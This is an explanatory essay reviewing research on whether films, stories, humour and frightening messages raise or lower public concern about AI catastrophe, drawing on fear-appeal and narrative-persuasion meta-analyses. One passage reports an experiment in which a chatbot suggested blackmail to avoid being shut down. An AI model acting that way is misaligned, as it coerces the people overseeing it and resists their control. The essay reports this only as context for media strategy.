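# Entertainment formats and public response to warnings of AI catastrophe

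## The question and how an answer can be measured

Entertainment framing means presenting a risk in a form meant for enjoyment, such as a film, a comedy, a thriller-like scenario or science-fiction imagery. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often reach the public this way. The most serious warnings are about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The researchers, charities and campaigners who take that risk seriously form a loose movement called AI safety. They disagree about whether entertainment framing helps their cause or makes it look foolish.

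The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that campaign groups are training and paying YouTube and TikTok creators to cover AI catastrophe. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, has switched from industry news to narrative videos about how a superhuman AI might take over, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

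On the other side, the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because listeners picture robots that hate humanity and a lone time traveller, and conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Piper and disagrees. In the *Terminator* films, a military AI called Skynet decides that humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. skluug thinks this is close enough to the real concern that denying the likeness is dishonest, and also throws away a frame of reference the audience already has. Matthew Yglesias also defends the comparison in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. Most people will never read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, but they do watch films.

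Piper's fear has some anecdotal support. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times". It is hard to tell from this jibe whether the film caused his disbelief or only gave him words for it.

A third position comes from general research on persuasion that did not involve AI. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 1,149 studies of 30 message-design choices, such as whether to tell a story or include a joke, and found that the choice usually made only a small difference to how persuasive the message was.

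That leaves three hypotheses to test:

- Raises: entertainment framing leaves people more concerned about AI catastrophe, and readier to act, than a sober warning would.
- Lowers: it leaves them less concerned, because they set the warning aside as only a joke or only a story. This setting aside is called message discounting.
- Little difference: the format hardly matters, and other things (the topic, the speaker, the strength of the evidence) do most of the work.

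All three compare an entertaining warning with a sober one. Much of the popular argument, including Yglesias's remark about *Superintelligence*, instead compares an entertaining warning with no warning at all. Both camps could be partly right, because a film could worry its audience more than no warning would but less than a good briefing would.

### What entertainment framing bundles together

The forum post *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* calls for a big film about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. Its author thinks the public dismisses Terminator-style dangers as silly, but also that a big film may be the only way to change public opinion. These views are compatible because the proposed film starts with flawed chatbots in 2025, destroys the world only in its last minutes and replaces the Terminator with something more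 familiar, perhaps swarms of drones that people had already accepted for mundane tasks. The author therefore objects to some elements of science fiction and wants others. Four of these elements need separate names.

Fictional status is whether the audience takes the events as invented. BBC's *AI threats* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, used the cartoon film *WALL-E* to illustrate how humanity might become wholly dependent on machines. Fictional status is the ingredient that most plainly invites audiences to discount a warning. BMJ's *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a commentary on two films about a killer doll, is more hopeful, arguing that horror and science fiction exaggerate but the ethical point survives.

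A text has story form if it presents a sequence of events with characters and an ending, whether real or invented. AI 2027, a scenario with dated events that its writers offer as a forecast, has all of these elements. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, likens it to a thriller, and the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 calls it disguised fan fiction. Because readers can disagree about whether a text is forecast or fiction, researchers have to ask them how they took it.

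A warning can use humour without being fiction or telling a story. For example, skluug jokes that AI risk came closest to political influence when Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays the Terminator, governed California. Spectacle or imagery can also appear on its own. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, a campaigner says that every article about their institute was once accompanied by pictures of the Terminator.

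A study that compares a whole film with a written report changes all four ingredients at once, usually changes the length and the speaker, and may also change the topic. In a message test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people, and that jobs and children were the strongest. So if a film about extinction does worse than a report about jobs, the subject may be the reason.

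### From attention to action

A warning can change six things, roughly in this order. Attention is whether people watch or read it. Perceived probability is how likely they think the catastrophe is. Concern is how worried they say they are, and it doesn't always follow probability. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30% but expects it in a hundred years. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the most important problems. Concern about extinction can rise while its salience stays the same, if worry about jobs has risen just as fast. Intention is what people say they will do. Action is what others observe them doing, such as donating, signing a petition or contacting a representative.

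The Communication Initiative summarises a long-standing account in which persuasion passes through attention, comprehension and acceptance, and any feature of a message may help at one stage and hurt at another. Spartz's most successful video illustrates the attention stage. It covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown, and it did poorly at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the company's own paper, and the video went on to 10 million views. The view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed the message. If a lurid title tripled the audience but halved the share who accepted the message (invented figures), the number of people persuaded would still rise by half.

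Later stages may not change together either. A frightening ending may raise concern but lower the intention to act if the viewer sees nothing worth doing. Stories can also prompt action that works against the warning. Marcus argues that tales of imminent superintelligence serve as marketing for the companies building it.

### What each kind of study can show

Of the common study designs, a randomised experiment identifies causes most clearly. Researchers randomly assign people to watch a film clip, read a sober text or do neither, and then question everyone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from what people saw.

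The drawback of an experiment is its artificial audience. Leeper (2016), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, takes up the psychologist Carl Hovland's old point that an experiment exposes everyone to a message, whereas outside the laboratory a message reaches mainly those who choose it. Leeper's study, with 879 American adults, concerned renewable-energy rules. Some participants read a randomly assigned argument, and others chose between two headlines. Among choosers told that the law would affect them, 88% picked the argument that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63% of those told that it probably would not.

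Such choices matter because a randomised experiment averages the effect over people who would have sought out the message and people who would have avoided it. Suppose hypothetically that a film raises concern by 10 points among the 30% who would choose to see it and lowers it by 2 points among the other 70%. The average effect in the experiment would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points. Among cinema audiences, who chose to see the film, it would be 10 points. Some designs estimate both effects by letting part of the sample choose what to watch and assigning the rest at random, as *Persuading the Enemy* does for partisan media.

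Forcing people to pay attention to a message can also make it seem more effective than it is. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* (2008) compared two survey experiments on facts about Medicare, the American health insurance programme, with a natural experiment on the same topic. The survey experiments produced double-digit gains in knowledge. In the natural experiment, most people learned little, except those who came across the facts in their preferred news source or had been unsure to begin with.

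A pre/post study surveys the same people before and after they watch a film. It measures change in each person, which a single survey cannot, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the film's effect from the effects of the week's news or of answering the same questions twice. The participants are usually people who had already decided to watch.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers is weaker still, mainly because of self-selection. People who buy a ticket to a film about AI takeover may have worried about AI beforehand, so if they are more concerned than everyone else, the film may not be the reason. Adjusting statistically for age, education or politics helps only to the extent that those traits explain the choice to watch.

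Poll trends cover the whole public, including people who heard of a film only from friends, but many causes can affect them at once. The same problem arises in the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroid defence, which skluug quotes in favour of fiction. A real comet had struck Jupiter, the news had covered it, and two asteroid films came out around the time that political support arrived. Polls can also miss small effects. If 5% of adults see a film and the share of them who are worried rises by 10 points, the national figure rises by only half a point, well within the margin of error of about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people.

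### Reading an effect size

Studies measure concern on different scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size, d. They subtract the unexposed group's average from the exposed group's average, then divide by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. For example, suppose concern is measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. If the average is 56 among people who saw a clip and 50 among people who didn't, d is 6 / 20 = 0.3.

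With bell-shaped scores, the average exposed person then scores higher than about 62% of the unexposed, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This does not show that the clip persuaded 62% of its viewers, or even 12%. In about 58 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of one exposed and one unexposed person, the exposed person is the more concerned.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's pooled results are correlations with a median of about 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2. Converted to d, the difference is about 0.13 between stories and non-stories, 0.24 between messages with and without humour, and 0.30 between vivid and pallid wording. Because these values compare two versions of a message, a small value is compatible with both versions working well or with neither working. The direction of the difference also varies a good deal. For 28 of the 30 message choices, a new study could plausibly find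 either a gain or a loss. The results therefore support "little difference" as a statement about averages much more than as a prediction about any particular film. The 30 choices do not include whether a message is fictional, which is the feature the "lowers" hypothesis relies on most.

Interventions also tend to change behaviour less than they change intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. According to McDermott (2016), it found that a change in intention of d = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of d = 0.36, a little over half as large. A study of AI warnings that measures only intentions therefore probably overstates what people will do.

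### Reach

An effect per person is only part of the answer, because formats differ enormously in how many people they reach. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. A rough calculation puts reach and persuasion together:

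total effect = reach × (share moved up − share moved down) × share of the effect that lasts

Every number in the table is invented.

| | Sober report | Popular film |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who become concerned | 30% | 6% |
| Share who stop being concerned | 5% | 4% |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 10% |
| Lasting net gain in concerned people | 2,500 | 20,000 |

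The report does about sixty times better per person, but the film's total gain is still eight times larger because it reaches so many more people. A net shift of a quarter of a percentage point in the film's audience would match the report's gain. If the film's 6% and 4% were swapped, however, it would leave 20,000 fewer people concerned, a loss eight times the size of the report's gain. With an audience that large, the result depends almost entirely on whether a very small net shift is positive or negative.

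Measuring small effects requires large samples. If roughly half the participants are concerned, an experiment with 500 people in each of two groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference between the groups, so it could not distinguish a 2-point gain from a 2-point loss. Distinguishing a 2-point difference from zero would take nearly 5,000 people in each group.

The calculation also gives every person equal weight. If policy depends on a few hundred officials who read reports and skip the film, the report's 2,500 people may matter more than the film's 20,000. Yglesias, though enthusiastic about *Terminator*, concedes in Slow Boring that mass awareness is not obviously important.

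## Meta-analyses of frightening messages

Most entertainment about AI catastrophe is frightening, and psychologists have been testing frightening messages since the 1950s, mainly on topics such as smoking, cancer and sexually transmitted disease. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat in order to persuade people to adopt a recommended response. *The Terminator* meets only half of this definition because it shows a threat without recommending a response, whereas a YouTube video that describes the same threat and asks viewers to write to their representative meets all of it.

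Professionals still disagree about the use of frightening messages. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Psychologists have tried to settle the matter with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials and give more weight to the more precise ones.

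### How fear is supposed to persuade

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist R. W. Rogers published in 1975, holds that people respond to a threat by making two judgements. In threat appraisal, they judge how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). In coping appraisal, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who think the threat is serious and the response is workable become motivated to protect themselves.

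Rogers's theory is mostly about reasoning. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* recounts, Kim Witte brought fear itself back into the account with the extended parallel process model. Her model, from 1992, puts the judgements in order and adds a second way for people to respond:

1. People judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and nothing changes.
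2. If it seems serious and personal, they become afraid, and the fear pushes them to judge the recommended response.
3. If the response seems workable, they act on the danger. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If it doesn't, they act on the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning against the messenger. This is fear control.

People who read that tetanus can kill and that a vaccine prevents it can book an appointment. If they read only that a superhuman AI may kill everyone within ten years, they have no comparable action to take, and the quickest way to feel better may be to decide that the warning is hype.

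The model has a simple testable form:

intention = a + b1·threat + b2·efficacy + b3·threat×efficacy

Here a is the level of intention when threat and efficacy are both zero, b1 is the effect of threat when efficacy is zero, b2 is the effect of efficacy when threat is zero, and b3 is how much each extra point of efficacy changes the effect of threat. One extra point of threat therefore changes intention by b1 + b3·efficacy.

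Suppose threat and efficacy run from 0 to 10 and intention from 0 to 100, with invented coefficients a = 30, b1 = −2, b2 = 1 and b3 = 0.5. Raising threat from 2 to 8 then raises intention from 42 to 54 for people whose efficacy is 8, but lowers it from 30 to 24 for people whose efficacy is 2. The effect of threat changes sign at an efficacy of 4, where −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.

The same equation gives no backfire with other coefficients. If b1 is 1 and b3 is 0.2, each point of threat adds 2.6 points of intention at an efficacy of 8 and 1.4 points at an efficacy of 2. Fear then works better with a good remedy but still works without one. Because b3 is positive in both cases, researchers can confirm that threat and efficacy interact without showing that fear ever does harm. To show harm, they have to find that threat lowers intention among people with low efficacy.

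### The largest pool of trials

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They included only experiments that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The pooled effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so the average person who saw the more frightening version was closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

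That comparison group varied across studies. Where a study offered several possible groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred people who had seen no message, then people who had seen a neutral one, then people who had seen a mildly frightening one. The 0.29 is therefore the effect of more frightening content compared with less frightening content or no message. It doesn't isolate the effect of fear, since a frightening message can also disgust people, anger them or tell them something new.

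Frightening messages raise fear more than they persuade. In the 71 samples where researchers asked participants how frightened they were, the frightening version raised fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. The gap appears wider for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and reporting fear, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 samples on driving safety, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A film may therefore frighten its audience without changing their minds much.

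Some features of the message, the behaviour and the audience went with larger effects:

| More effective | d (samples) | Less effective | d (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the response works or is doable | 0.43 (92) | No such statement | 0.21 (154) |
| Recommends a one-time act | 0.43 (82) | Recommends a repeated act | 0.21 (166) |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 (78) | Stresses neither | 0.12 (17) |

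Messages that stressed severity alone, by far the most common type, had an effect of 0.23. Effects rose by about 0.03 for every extra ten percentage points of women in the sample. Messages in 89 of the 248 studies mentioned death, but this did not make the difference predicted by terror management theory, which describes how people react to reminders of mortality.

Two smaller comparisons are directly relevant to film. Written messages had an effect of 0.36, against 0.20 for pictures and videos. University students showed an effect of 0.34, against 0.14 for samples of the general population. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so Tannenbaum and colleagues count them as no difference, but the lower estimates were for visual media and the general population, the categories that apply to a film for the general public. Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation, also called *Appealing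 to Fear* (2015), uses the same data and adds a test of vividness, in which messages with graphic, attention-grabbing images had almost the same effect as plainer ones.

More horror may not help much either. Only 21 samples came from studies with at least three levels of frightening content, which allow a comparison between high and moderate levels. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that extra fright may add nothing above a certain level, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss.

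### Whether fear backfires

The 2015 article is best known for concluding that there are "no identified circumstances under which they [fear appeals] backfire". This conclusion is about averages. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted the samples by message, behaviour and audience, and no category had an average effect clearly below zero.

Individual messages vary widely in their effect. About 85% of the variation between the samples reflected real differences in effect rather than sampling error. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the true effects a standard deviation of between 0.4 and 0.5 around the average of 0.29. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them are negative.

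In the dissertation, 12 of 248 samples showed a statistically significant backfire: 9 of the 154 without an efficacy statement and 3 of the 94 with one. If no message had truly backfired, chance would have produced about six such results at most, so some of the 12 are probably real. Tannenbaum found no significant difference between the two rates (5.8% and 3.2%), though with so few cases only a large difference would have been significant.

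In Witte's model, fear appeals backfire because of low efficacy, and other meta-analyses give this more support. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, while those with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that most of the literature couldn't test the model. They included only the six studies they found that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured behaviour. In these, threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy affected behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that their materials raise efficacy. Their result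 is milder than the first invented case above, because extra threat had no detectable effect at low efficacy. This makes it a waste of effort, but the studies didn't show that it does harm.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

A message can tell people that the recommended response works, that they can carry it out, or both. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014) reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that this information about coping matters more than information about the threat, especially when it builds self-efficacy.

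Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy information and reached a different conclusion. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an overall effect of 0.31. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the response works and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. The effect was about the same whether messages told people that they were capable of the response (0.29) or not (0.31).

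The meta-analysis then compared frightening messages with one another, using the 15 papers that had varied efficacy information experimentally. Adding efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79. Information about response efficacy alone had about as large an effect (0.73) as both kinds together (0.81). This 0.79 and the 0.71 from Peters and colleagues suggest that adding a credible remedy to a frightening message increases its effect more than making it frightening did, although both figures come from small sets of studies.

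The case against self-efficacy is weaker than it looks. Only one of the 84 papers in the main analysis varied self-efficacy information independently of response efficacy. Many of the recommended actions were also easy, such as using a condom or getting a vaccination, and people who already know they can do something gain little from being told so.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Three of the meta-analyses report figures that can stand side by side:

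| | Trials admitted | Outcomes | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any with a more and a less frightening condition | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Peters and colleagues | Only those that varied both threat and efficacy | Behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Similar to Tannenbaum, if the efficacy content was clear | Intentions, behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

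All three meta-analyses found that fear has a larger effect when the message offers a remedy. Their findings differ on the effect of fear without one, mainly because they used different rules for including studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared studies whose messages included an efficacy statement with studies whose messages didn't. The two groups may also differ in topic, audience and quality, so the efficacy statements may not have caused the gap between 0.43 and 0.21. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem by including only studies in which researchers varied both fear and efficacy, but only six studies qualified.

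An experiment that crosses threat with efficacy has four groups and would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as theirs (0.31 at high efficacy and zero at low efficacy). The studies pooled by Tannenbaum and colleagues had an average sample of 110. Most single studies of that size would miss the interaction even if Witte's model were correct.

The choice of outcome also matters. Witte and Allen counted defensive responses, which Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't. Both could therefore be right about the same message, because it may push some people to act and others to stop listening while the average intention to act still rises.

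The difference between measuring intention and measuring behaviour explains less than one would expect. The dissertation reports an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and 0.27 on behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found a larger gap, with only about half of a change in intention carrying through to behaviour, but they looked at both outcomes in the same experiments, whereas the dissertation's two averages come largely from different ones. Much of the behaviour in the dissertation was also self-reported, which is weaker evidence than observed action.

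Publication bias arises when successful trials are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. It could inflate every figure in the table, but the checks found little sign of it. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, dissertations and conference papers had an average effect of 0.32, slightly higher than the 0.28 in journal articles. Bigsby and Albarracín used a statistical model that estimates how many weak results are missing, and the correction changed their estimate by no more than 0.01. These checks work less well for detecting the bias that arises when researchers measure several outcomes and report only the best one.

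The two larger meta-analyses are not independent. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and the 2022 search started from the 2015 list of studies, reused about half of its samples and added only 15 new comparisons. Both found an effect of about 0.3, but mostly from the same evidence.

There is good evidence that frightening messages have a small positive effect on average, and fairly good evidence that offering a credible response makes that effect larger. The evidence does not prove that frightening messages without a response do harm, and the six studies that tested this most cleanly suggest that they have no effect.

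### From smoking to AI catastrophe

None of this evidence concerns AI catastrophe. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis were about health, and their search ended in September 2019, years before most people had used a chatbot. Whether the results apply to AI warnings depends on how closely those warnings resemble warnings about health risks such as tetanus.

Some of the trials used threats that participants had never heard of, such as a supposed link between coffee and a painful muscle condition. These trials are a closer match for warnings of AI takeover, which can sound invented, than trials about a familiar danger such as lung cancer. The messages had about the same effect on people who had not yet begun to respond to the threat (0.30), a group that includes those participants, as on people already acting on it (0.34). An unfamiliar threat isn't in itself an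 obstacle, at least when a researcher presents it as fact.

Warnings of AI catastrophe differ from most of the messages tested in the trials in the response they can recommend. Most of the tested messages recommend something that protects the person who does it. A vaccinated person, for example, is safer even if nobody else gets the vaccine. Ordinary people can't protect themselves from human extinction in this way. They can mainly take political action, such as signing a petition, donating to a campaign or writing to a representative. Such acts work only if many others join in, and if they work, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing.

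This makes response efficacy hard to offer honestly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough people write to their representatives, a 30% chance that legislators then pass a law, and a 40% chance that the law prevents the catastrophe. The campaign has a 6% chance of success (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4), and one person's letter contributes a tiny fraction of that. These numbers are invented, but even with more optimistic ones, a letter would be far less effective than a vaccine. Self-efficacy is high, since almost anyone can sign a petition, but if Bigsby and Albarracín are right, it adds little to a warning's effect and response efficacy helps more.

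People do vote and march, however, so they evidently don't judge political acts only by the difference that one person makes. They may consider whether people acting together can succeed. The belief that they can is called collective efficacy, and none of these meta-analyses separated it from the personal kinds of efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues list as an open question whether fear appeals work differently when the recommended act protects someone close to the person instead of the person. Protecting strangers, or people not yet born, is even further removed from protecting oneself.

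The few trials on shared problems are the closest match to warnings about AI, and their results are mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 in 13 samples on the environment or society, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded attitudes, found an effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons, about a fifth of their overall figure. Perhaps frightening messages about shared problems change what people think more than what they do, though different samples could also explain the gap. Researchers have since run much larger trials on climate change, which provide better evidence.

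The finding that fear rarely backfires may also depend on the studies' focus on health. People who read a leaflet with no efficacy statement don't necessarily feel helpless. Bigsby and Albarracín repeat Witte and Allen's point that people who get no efficacy information fall back on what they already believe, and most people already believe that condoms and toothbrushes work. An audience for AI warnings may have no such belief. In the equation, readers' efficacy might be 6 after a health message without an efficacy statement, but 2 after a similar message about AI.

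The closest test of that situation is a message that says the response is unreliable, for instance that condoms can fail. In 17 such comparisons, the frightening version still had a positive effect of 0.23. This is weak evidence against the idea that hopeless warnings backfire, because the comparisons covered only 1,311 people and a condom that sometimes fails is still much more useful than a petition that will probably fail.

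Severity and susceptibility also affect how people respond to a message. A message about extinction is as severe as a message can be, but in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, stressing severity alone had no reliable effect on behaviour (the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed personal risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). In the dissertation, all nine messages that significantly backfired without an efficacy statement were high in severity and low in personal risk. An AI film in which the world ends decades from now, around characters the viewer doesn't resemble, fits that description, unlike a story about the viewer's own town next year. However, the nine messages also all concerned repeated behaviour, so low personal risk may not be why they backfired.

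The most relevant result for choosing between an entertaining warning and a sober one may be that high fear was no more persuasive than moderate fear. A plain report that AI could kill everyone is already frightening, so if the effect of fear has a ceiling, a thriller on the same subject could gain little by being scarier. It would have to do better in some other way, such as holding attention or reaching more people. Fear may also work differently over the length of a film, which raises and lowers its audience's fear many times in two hours. Bigsby and Albarracín note that when researchers follow the same person over time, instead of comparing different people, the relation between fear and persuasion is curved, so more fear doesn't keep producing more persuasion. Very few studies have followed people in this way.

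Witte's model also complicates the "lowers" hypothesis. A viewer who says "it's only a film" may be discounting the warning because it is fiction, or may be managing fear because there seems to be nothing to do about the threat. If viewers are discounting fiction, presenting the same events as a factual forecast should make them take the events more seriously, and adding a workable response should make little difference. If they are managing fear, a workable response should help, and a factual label could strengthen the denial by making the threat harder to escape.

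## Experiments on stories, humour and the label "fiction"

Psychologists test whether people discount a warning because it is fiction by giving everyone the same story, telling some readers that it really happened and others that a writer made it up, and comparing what they believe afterwards. The story usually persuades readers about as much when it is labelled as fiction as when it is labelled as true. The leading explanation is that people absorbed in a story don't stop to check it.

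### Absorption and counterarguing

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption "narrative transportation". The reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings focus on the story's events, and the reader temporarily loses track of the surrounding room and of facts that contradict the plot. They measured it with a 15-item questionnaire about, for example, how easily readers could picture the events and how much their minds wandered.

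The main text, "Murder at the Mall", comes from a bestseller about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The text doesn't argue that malls are dangerous or that patients need supervision. But across three experiments with 440 students, readers who were more transported into the story thought such violence was more common than other readers did and, less reliably, favoured tighter restrictions on patients.

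These were only correlations, and people who already feared malls might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict transportation. They then tried to change transportation, using a gentler story in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg, refuse to harm each other. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (about nine years old), which made them less absorbed.

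On a 7-point scale of agreement with the story's implied lessons about loyalty, students who hadn't read it averaged 4.50, those who read it while hunting for words averaged 4.65, and ordinary readers averaged 4.86. The distraction therefore removed more than half of the story's effect, perhaps partly because it made the story harder to follow. The distracted students remembered the plot slightly less well, and the gap in beliefs was no longer statistically significant once Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a recall test.

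Absorption is usually thought to change beliefs by reducing counterarguing, the silent objections people raise when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In one experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back over the murder story and circle any "false notes". Highly transported readers circled about 4 on average and the others about 10. But noticing false notes could also make it harder to stay absorbed. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, found that transportation rises with perceived realism, which is consistent with either explanation. If absorption depends on perceived realism, viewers who find an AI takeover plot silly would not become absorbed enough for it to reduce their counterarguing.

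*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) summarises two theories that build on this idea. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed in 2002 that people following a plot and its characters have neither the wish nor the spare attention to argue with the story's message. Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model, from 2008, distinguishes several kinds of resistance and matches them to features of entertainment. In her model, involvement in the plot hides the attempt to persuade, so viewers don't feel pressured and don't resist. Involvement with a character creates trust, so viewers will listen to things from the character that they would reject from a campaigner.

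*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found almost identical effects for dramas made to persuade (0.23) and ordinary entertainment (0.24). If audiences can tell the two apart, this suggests that a programme doesn't have to hide its attempt to persuade. However, a skilfully made drama may hide its purpose, and researchers had tested the two kinds on different topics and in different settings.

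### How much a story adds

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), Braddock and Dillard pooled studies that compared people who had received a story with people who hadn't. The correlations between exposure and agreement with the story were 0.17 for beliefs (37 comparisons), 0.19 for attitudes (40) and 0.17 for intentions (28), equivalent to a d of 0.35 to 0.4. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, or a d of nearly 0.5, but it came from only five studies with 978 people.

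The meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues is larger, and it is more relevant to films because it covers only film, television, radio and podcasts. It includes 77 experiments with 24,380 people. In 63 of these experiments, the comparison group received no message or an unrelated one, and the pooled effect was 0.24.

Choosing between an entertaining warning and a sober one requires a harder comparison, between a story and a non-story with equivalent content. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies of this kind, nearly all about health, that measured effects both immediately and later. Rahmani and colleagues also found 14 such comparisons. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

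| Outcome | Story against no relevant message (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story against non-story (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story against non-story, immediately (Oschatz and Marker) | Story against non-story, later (Oschatz and Marker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01* | 0.02* | 0.11* |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44* | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11* | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14* | – | 0.15 |
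| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.23* | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Stories clearly persuade, but only slightly more than plain messages. Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.14 for stories, close to the 0.13 in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015), which covered 25 studies with 9,330 people. Rahmani and colleagues' estimate is larger, at 0.23, but its range (−0.13 to 0.60) includes a sizeable advantage, no advantage and a small disadvantage.

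The smallest differences are for beliefs, such as how common a disease is. This fits *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages in which statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more effect on intentions. It attributes the pattern to statistics appealing more to thought, which suits beliefs and attitudes, and stories appealing more to feeling, which suits intentions. The studies in the table have different results for attitudes, but all of them suggest that stories have little advantage in changing beliefs. If that carries over to AI, a film would be little better than a briefing at changing how likely people think a catastrophe is, though it might still raise their concern more.

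Transportation, the supposed cause of stories' immediate advantage, also explains little of it in Oschatz and Marker's estimates. Stories raised transportation by 0.21, and each unit of transportation raised persuasion by 0.05, so the path through transportation contributes about 0.01 (0.21 × 0.05). With transportation held constant, an advantage of 0.13 remains. Less than a tenth of the effect therefore passes through transportation, although only seven studies supplied data and questionnaires may measure absorption badly. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) got different results when they gave exactly the same narrative treatment to different samples, and they warn against treating transportation and reduced counterarguing as general laws.

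Rahmani and colleagues found effects of about 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, with an interval that includes zero, so films about AI probably do less in ordinary life than in a study. Only four experiments measured salience. Their combined estimate of 0.16 could easily be zero, and none compared stories with non-stories on that outcome, so we don't know whether a story raises the salience of an issue more than a report does. In every head-to-head comparison, people were shown a message they had not chosen.

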